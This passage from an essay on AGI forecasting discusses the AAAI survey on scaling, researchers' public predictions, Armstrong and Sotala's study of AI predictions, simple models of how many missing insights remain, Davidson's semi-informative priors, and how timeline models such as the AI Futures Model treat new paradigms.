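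That headline is about language models, but the question covered every current approach to AI. The question was also only about scaling, while AI companies constantly improve their methods too. A researcher could therefore be among the 76 per cent without believing that AI needs a conceptual revolution. They might think that larger copies of today's systems will never amount to AGI, but that larger systems with ten more years of ordinary improvements will.

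Suppose somebody had asked in 2020 whether a much larger GPT-3 would solve open problems in mathematics. "No" would have been a defensible answer, because the systems that later did so also relied on reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning was already decades old, so that answer would not have implied that the field first needed a new fundamental idea.

Another limit of the survey is that respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55 per cent chose reasoning, but only 31 per cent chose AI systems with bodies, such as robots. If only 31 per cent chose AGI too, the 76 per cent would be about 112 people with a particular interest in the subject. The survey is also old for this field. AAAI published it in March 2025, only a few months after the first reasoning models, and there seems to be no newer survey of similar size that repeats the question.

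Another result is easy to misread for the same reason. The Decoder reports that over 60 per cent of researchers think a system with human-like reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic. (Symbolic AI uses explicit rules and statements, whereas a neural network uses learned numbers.) The figure in AAAI is 61.8 per cent, apparently of the people who chose the topic of reasoning, which would be about a third of the whole sample. It is also unclear how to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. For example, people could reasonably disagree about whether a language model that checks its proofs in Lean, a symbolic tool, is 5 per cent symbolic or 50 per cent.

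The AAAI report describes current designs as bad at long-term planning, unable to keep learning after training, and lacking the kind of memory people have for events. Forecasters can follow progress on each of these weaknesses, but not on one that nobody has noticed.

### What prominent researchers have said

Yann LeCun, then the chief AI scientist at Meta, gave the best-known negative answer. According to Fortune (2025), he told a news agency in February 2025 that researchers would not reach human-level AI "by just scaling up LLMs" (large language models). He still held this view in September 2026. However, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, a 2026 Astral Codex Ten post, notes that LeCun thinks the first AGI may well use deep learning, but not a language model. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, another critic of language models, expects deep learning to be combined with something else.

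*AGI, ASI, A\*I*, a post on John D. Cook's blog, collects remarks on the same question by several people who have run leading AI laboratories. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, said in late 2025 that he didn't think everything would be transformed "if you just 100x the scale". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks that "maybe there's one or two big innovations needed". He describes his company's effort as half scaling and half innovation, and bets that AGI will take both.

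Sam Altman's position is less clear. In January 2025 he claimed that OpenAI knew how to build AGI, and a month later he wrote that systems that start to point to AGI were coming into view. About fourteen months after the January claim, he said he would bet that somebody will find a new architecture that improves on the Transformer by as much as the Transformer improved on the LSTM. Marcus, in *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling*, treats this as an admission that AGI requires such a breakthrough. But Altman said only that he would bet on somebody finding a large improvement, which is compatible with reaching AGI more slowly without it.

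Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the first Transformers were about 352 times as efficient as LSTMs at the scale of 2023. If training compute keeps growing fourfold a year, it will grow by that factor in a little over four years. Without a new architecture that brought a similar gain, reaching the same performance would therefore take about four more years of compute growth, provided the old architecture could reach it at all.

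Dario Amodei has been the most confident of the five. Fortune quotes him as saying AGI could come as early as 2026, and in the remark on Cook's blog he says that "eyeballing" the rate of improvement suggests 2026 or 2027. This extrapolation doesn't depend on any view about where the next improvements will come from. "As early as" gives only the near end of a range, so that forecast is hard to refute.

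All these people have something at stake. Fortune points out that predictions of imminent AGI help to justify spending hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware. Academics with small budgets have the opposite interest, because their work matters more if progress depends more on ideas than on chips. The disagreement is also smaller than it sounds. Hassabis, Sutskever and LeCun all think scaling alone is not enough, but the one or two innovations Hassabis has in mind might be no more novel than the methods behind o1. John Schulman, another co-founder of OpenAI, said that "it's hard to know what we need".

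### Forecasts that need work and forecasts that need insight

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, divided forecasts of AI into those that assume it will come from "grind", meaning a lot of work and money, and those that assume it needs new and unexpected ideas. They argued that people predict grind fairly well. Video games involve plenty of creative work, for example, but studios rarely miss their release dates by decades. Insight is much harder to predict. Mathematicians seldom try to say when somebody will prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers from 1859, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. If AI needs an insight, researchers don't know what it is, which makes its timing harder still to predict.

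Armstrong and Sotala warn against trusting a forecast just because it assumes grind, even though forecasts of that type are more reliable. A forecaster first has to show that grind is enough, and many of the forecasts they read skipped that step. A typical one estimated how many operations a second the brain performs, worked out when a computer would match that rate, and gave that as the date for AI. Armstrong and Sotala thought plans to scan a human brain and simulate it on a computer were among the few that made a convincing case for grind alone, presumably because copying a brain doesn't require anyone to understand how it thinks.

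They also studied 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. The predicted dates often differed by fifty years. About a third of the predictions put AI 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death, which gives little support to the popular theory that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying.

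Armstrong and Sotala's most famous finding, that experts' predictions looked just like everybody else's, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the public data had no column recording who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently used a column recording how each prediction was made, in which "expert authority" meant roughly that the prediction rested on an expert's unexplained intuition. Several people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, were therefore counted as both experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong re-sorted the predictions by profession.

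| Who made the prediction | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups now look quite different, although Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse". People who work on AGI may know more about it than others do, or they may have chosen the work because they already thought AGI was near. The table doesn't show which explanation is right or which group was more accurate. When Armstrong and Sotala wrote, only 15 of the predictions had failed, and most of the others couldn't yet be checked.

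The rest of their case against expert dates doesn't depend on the mistake. They drew on psychological research showing that experts perform better when a task is repetitive, when it can be broken into parts, and above all when they soon find out whether a judgement was right. A weather forecaster finds out the next day, while someone who predicts AGI in twenty years gets feedback only once and may wait two decades for it. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, a follow-up study by Armstrong and two co-authors, examined five predictions. It again found experts overconfident, and also found that explicit models did better than expert judgement.

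### Experts and benchmarks

Forecasts of benchmark scores give experts much quicker feedback, and these forecasts have tended to be too cautious. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and skilled amateur forecasters, said in 2026 that recent benchmark results suggested its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

This is a good reason to discount an expert's claim that some test will stay out of reach for years, but a weaker reason to expect AGI sooner. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI systems to score 90 per cent on a mathematics test next year. One thinks AGI will follow within five years, and the other thinks it needs an idea that may take fifty years to find. A score of 90 per cent would not show which of them is right about AGI.

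Benchmarks also can't measure abilities that nobody has thought to test, and they usually leave out abilities that are hard to score, such as choosing a good research question. So an expert could underestimate progress on every benchmark and still be too optimistic about AGI.

Benchmark forecasts partly test how well forecasters allow for new ideas. Anyone who predicted in 2023 what AI would score in 2025 had to allow for reasoning models, knowingly or not. But a two-year forecast mostly covers ideas that researchers are already trying out, whereas the ideas that matter for a thirty-year forecast may not exist yet.

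### How the number of missing insights changes a forecast

A simple model shows why it matters whether progress depends on a few insights or many. Suppose AGI needs *k* more insights, and researchers find them one at a time, at random but at a constant average rate of *r* a year. The average wait for all of them is then *k* / *r* years, with a standard deviation of √*k* / *r* years.

One insight at a rate of 0.2 a year takes five years on average, as do twenty insights at a rate of 4 a year, but the two forecasts are otherwise very different.

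| | One insight, 0.2 a year | Twenty insights, 4 a year |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 5 years | 5 years |
| Range from the 10th to the 90th percentile | 0.5 to 11.5 years | 3.6 to 6.5 years |
| Chance of AGI within 2 years | 33% | about 0.03% |
| Chance of still waiting after 10 years | 14% | about 0.02% |

If AGI requires twenty more insights, early and late discoveries largely cancel out, which makes its arrival easier to predict. If it requires only one, AGI might arrive next spring or not for fifteen years. Two experts may therefore both forecast 2031 but disagree about how early or late AGI could arrive, which anyone preparing for it would want to know.

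Nobody knows *k*, though, which makes the range wider still. One forecaster might be sure that exactly three insights remain, while another thinks that one, three and five are equally likely. At a rate of 0.2 insights a year, both expect to wait 15 years on average, but the second forecaster's range is wider.

| | Exactly three insights | One, three or five |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 15 years | 15 years |
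| Standard deviation | 8.7 years | 11.9 years |
| Chance of AGI within 5 years | 8% | 24% |
| Chance of still waiting after 30 years | 6% | 12% |

The standard deviation rises because the variance of the wait is the average of *k* plus the variance of *k*, all divided by *r*². That is 3 / 0.04, or 75, for the first forecaster and (3 + 2.67) / 0.04, or about 142, for the second. The second forecaster is less certain, which makes very early and very late dates both more likely and triples the chance of AGI arriving within five years. This contradicts the common assumption that someone who admits to knowing less about AI should expect it later.

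The second forecaster can also learn from waiting. If 15 years pass without AGI, the chance that it needs only one insight falls from 33 per cent to 4 per cent, and the chance that it needs five insights rises to 63 per cent.

The model is only as good as its rate, and people can get very different rates from the same history. Astral Codex Ten lists six landmarks on the way to modern language models:

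- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the Transformer in 2017
- training on human feedback, which led to chatbots, in 2022
- reasoning models in 2024

Counting all six gives a rate of about 0.08 a year, and counting only the four since 2010 gives 0.25. If Hassabis is right that one or two innovations are missing, the average wait would be about 12 years for one or 25 years for two at the slower rate, and 4 or 8 years at the faster rate. Anyone who doubts that chatbots belong on a list with deep learning would get different estimates.

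The expected wait also depends on whether the insights must come in order. In the model, each one has to come before the next, so finding three takes 15 years on average. If researchers could look for all three at the same time, each with a rate of 0.2 a year, finding them all would take 9.2 years on average. If any one of the three were enough, the average wait would be 1.7 years. Armstrong and Sotala say this last possibility would make insight easier to forecast, but that a forecaster would need good grounds for assuming it.

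A constant rate is a simplification too. The number of AI researchers has grown quickly, and AI systems now do some of the research, which should raise the rate. But the remaining insights may be harder to find than the earlier ones, which would lower the rate.

### Davidson's estimate from years of failure

If the rate is also unknown, one option is to estimate it from how long people have tried and failed. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when the field of AI began, and has since heard only how much effort researchers were putting in and that AGI hadn't arrived. He asks what that person should believe. By AGI he means programs that can do virtually any intellectual task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

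As Epoch AI explains in a guide to the method, each calendar year counts as one attempt to build AGI. Every attempt has the same chance of succeeding, but nobody knows what it is. The forecaster picks *f*, the chance of success in the first year. After *n* years of failure, the chance for the next year is

1 / (*n* + 1/*f*)

If *f* is 1/300, the forecaster in effect starts with 300 imaginary years of observation that include one success. Seventy real years of failure bring the total to 370, so the chance of success in the next year is 1 in 370, or about 0.27 per cent. The chance of success within the next ten years is 2.6 per cent.

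Laplace's rule, which estimates how long a trend will last from how long it has already lasted, is a special case with *f* equal to 1/2. Davidson rejects that value for AGI because it implies the field's founders had a 50 per cent chance of success in their first year and 91 per cent in their first ten. He prefers values between 1/1000 and 1/100, with a central estimate of 1/300. The table uses 70 years of failure, from 1956 to 2026.

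| Chance in the first year (*f*) | Chance next year | Chance within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 in 72 | 12% |
| 1/100 | 1 in 170 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 1 in 370 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 1 in 1,070 | 0.9% |

Under the formula, the long history of failure should lower forecasts only slightly. With *f* at 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only from 1 in 300 to 1 in 370. This weakens the common argument that nobody should believe AI researchers now because they have been promising human-level AI since the 1950s. Anyone who gives a much lower yearly chance must have thought from the start that AGI would take many centuries, and needs a reason for that other than the failures.

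Forecasters choose *f*, and the table shows that the result depends mainly on this choice. Davidson concedes that the inputs are "highly subjective". He tries to narrow them by looking at comparable cases, including 11 ambitious projects in science and engineering that took a median of 75 years to complete. This list leaves out projects that people are still working on or have given up, so it may make ambitious projects look quicker than they are.

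The start date is a matter of judgement too. Somebody might count from 2000, arguing that no serious attempt at AGI was possible until computers were roughly as powerful as a brain. With *f* at 1/100, this raises the ten-year chance from 5.6 to 7.4 per cent. A year may also be the wrong unit. Far more people work on AI now than in 1960, so a year of research today surely counts for more. When Davidson counted researchers' years of work instead of calendar years, his central estimate for AGI by 2036 rose from 4 per cent to 8, and when he counted increases in compute it rose to 15. His overall estimate was 8 per cent, though he thought choices leading to anything from 1 to 18 per cent were plausible.

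A more serious problem for anyone using the method now is that the person in isolation has never heard of GPT-4 or of AI systems that prove new theorems. Davidson wrote in 2021 that his figures for the next few years were probably too high, because the best systems of the time were nowhere near AGI. Five years later, the evidence the method leaves out mostly suggests that they are too low. The method is useful as a starting point, or for arguing with someone who thinks the history of failure settles the question, but 2.6 per cent is not a sensible estimate for the next decade.

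Davidson's basic model in effect assumes that one insight is left and that the rate of finding it is unknown. He also tried models in which researchers had to complete several steps in order. In these, the yearly chance of AGI is very low for the first few decades, because nobody could finish all the steps so quickly, then rises to a peak and slowly declines. After a few decades, these models agreed with the basic model to within a factor of two, because someone cut off from news of the research can't tell how many steps have been completed, and only one might be left.

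### Whether unknown unknowns only cause delay

Many forecasters allow for unknown unknowns by adding a few years to their first estimate. This makes sense if surprises usually cause delays. In a discussion of AI forecasts, the commenter davidconrad wrote that the surprises he had met in civil engineering and in launching consumer products were mostly obstacles. But he thought that in computer chips and solar panels, good surprises had been about as common as bad ones, or even more common. He asked why these fields differ.

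One answer he received was that his engineering projects showed the planning fallacy, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. On this view, the delays came more from bad forecasting than from bad luck. People probably also make the two kinds of forecast differently. An engineer planning a bridge lists the necessary jobs and adds up the time they will take, so a forgotten job can only make the total longer. Someone forecasting the price of solar panels extends a line through past prices, which already reflect the unexpected problems and improvements of the past few decades. The next surprise could therefore put the price above or below the line.

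Some AI forecasts are plans, and others extend a trend. A forecaster who lists the abilities that present systems lack, such as continual learning and long-term planning, and estimates how long each will take has good reason to add time, because the list will almost certainly be incomplete. A forecaster who extends the trend in the Epoch Capabilities Index would need a particular reason to think that future surprises will be worse than past ones.

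Progress may slow because spending can't grow fourfold a year forever and the easy improvements may run out. Human-level AI may also need some ability that people take for granted. A trend in test scores wouldn't reveal this obstacle, and developers would learn about it only when a system that does well on every test turns out to be useless at some ordinary job.

The case for unexpected shortcuts rests on fission and ceramic superconductors, where people had believed in a limit that didn't exist. In AI, the shortcut could be a published method that researchers passed over because it did badly in small tests. AI systems could also find shortcuts themselves. And developers may not need everything on the list of missing abilities, just as engineers built aeroplanes without working out how to make wings flap.

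Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in exactly ten years, then allows a 20 per cent chance of an obstacle that doubles the time and a 20 per cent chance of a shortcut that halves it. The average wait rises to 11 years, because the obstacle adds ten years and the shortcut saves only five. But the forecast now includes a 20 per cent chance of AGI within five years, which the original ruled out. Adding a year to the original date would give the same average but miss this possibility.

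Unforeseen obstacles can shift the date of AGI more than shortcuts can, and the difference grows as the expected date gets closer. If AGI is 30 years away, a shortcut might save 25 of them. If it's three years away, no shortcut can save more than three, but an obstacle could still delay it by decades. So people who expect AGI very soon should mostly worry that unknown unknowns will delay it, while people who expect it late in the century should worry at least as much that it will arrive sooner.

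### New paradigms in forecasting models

A few forecasters have built missing ideas directly into their models. The research organization Median Group's model, described in *New version of the Median Group's interactive AI timelines model*, assumes that AI progress comes from accumulating insights, defined as fundamental advances in understanding that let a system do more with the same resources. It separates the effect of insights from that of extra compute. Someone has to decide what counts as an insight, so the model has the same difficulty as the list of six landmarks.

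Most recent models avoid the problem by not counting insights. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) predicts when AI systems will reach milestones such as the Automated Coder, which would fully automate programming, and superintelligence, which would be much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. In the model's three stages, AI first automates coding, then automates "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments worth running, and finally speeds up the research that improves it.

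None of these stages is the arrival of a new paradigm. The model represents new ideas only through the overall speed of research, so a discovery as important as the Transformer would look like a period of slightly faster progress. That is reasonable if better coders and better judgement about experiments are enough to find new ideas. If more experiments won't reveal an idea that progress depends on, the model's dates will be too early, and a forecaster couldn't tell this from its stages.

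Someone with this worry could add the insight by hand. Suppose a model puts AGI six years away, and a forecaster thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that AGI also needs one unforeseen insight. Suppose also that researchers would start looking for the insight only after those six years, and would find it at a rate of 0.2 a year, or in five years on average. The average date then becomes 1.5 years later, which is 30 per cent of five. The median doesn't move, because there is still a 70 per cent chance that no insight is needed, but the 90th percentile becomes about five and a half years later. This adjustment could count the same ideas twice. If the model's rate of progress comes from years in which researchers discovered the Transformer and reasoning models, that rate already reflects some insights of that size.

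Ordinary assumptions can shift a forecast as much as a missing paradigm. In the model that the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, full automation of coding comes about three to five years later than in its previous model. Much of the change came from a lower estimate of how much AI speeds up research before it can do all the coding. A forecaster who assumes that one more insight is certain to be needed, and that such insights arrive at a rate of 0.2 a year, also adds five years on average.

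Astral Codex Ten argues that a missing paradigm would hardly affect the forecast. The first part of the argument uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. The Transformer is nine years old, so the median wait for the next idea of that importance is nine more years. The chance of still waiting after *s* more years is 9 / (9 + *s*), which gives a 25 per cent chance of such an idea within three years. For an idea as important as deep learning, which the post dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25 per cent in a little over five years. The post points out that this is about as soon as many people expect AGI *without* a new paradigm.

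This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks "AI needs a new paradigm" means "AI is a long way off". But it gives the chance of finding *some* idea as important as the Transformer, and that idea may not be the missing one. If AGI needs two such ideas, or one particular idea among several, the wait will be longer. The figure also depends on the starting point. Counting from the reasoning models of 2024 would give a median of only two years.

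The second part of the argument is about what companies would do. Language models still improve as developers make them larger, so no laboratory has much reason to risk its budget on something else. If they stopped improving, according to the post, there would be a few months of confusion while the laboratories tried out proposals they already had, and then progress would return to its earlier rate. Getting from the Transformer to ChatGPT took five years, but developers spent most of that time building larger systems, and the next paradigm could use the data centres that companies already own.

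The history of the Transformer supports part of this, since researchers had most of its components before they needed them. Large budgets would also help with methods whose advantages appear only at scale, because a company could afford to test many of them properly. But the prediction of a few months' delay depends on somebody having already proposed the right idea. If nobody has thought of it, as Darwin never thought of a common cause for family resemblance, companies could spend years and enormous sums testing existing proposals and find that none works.
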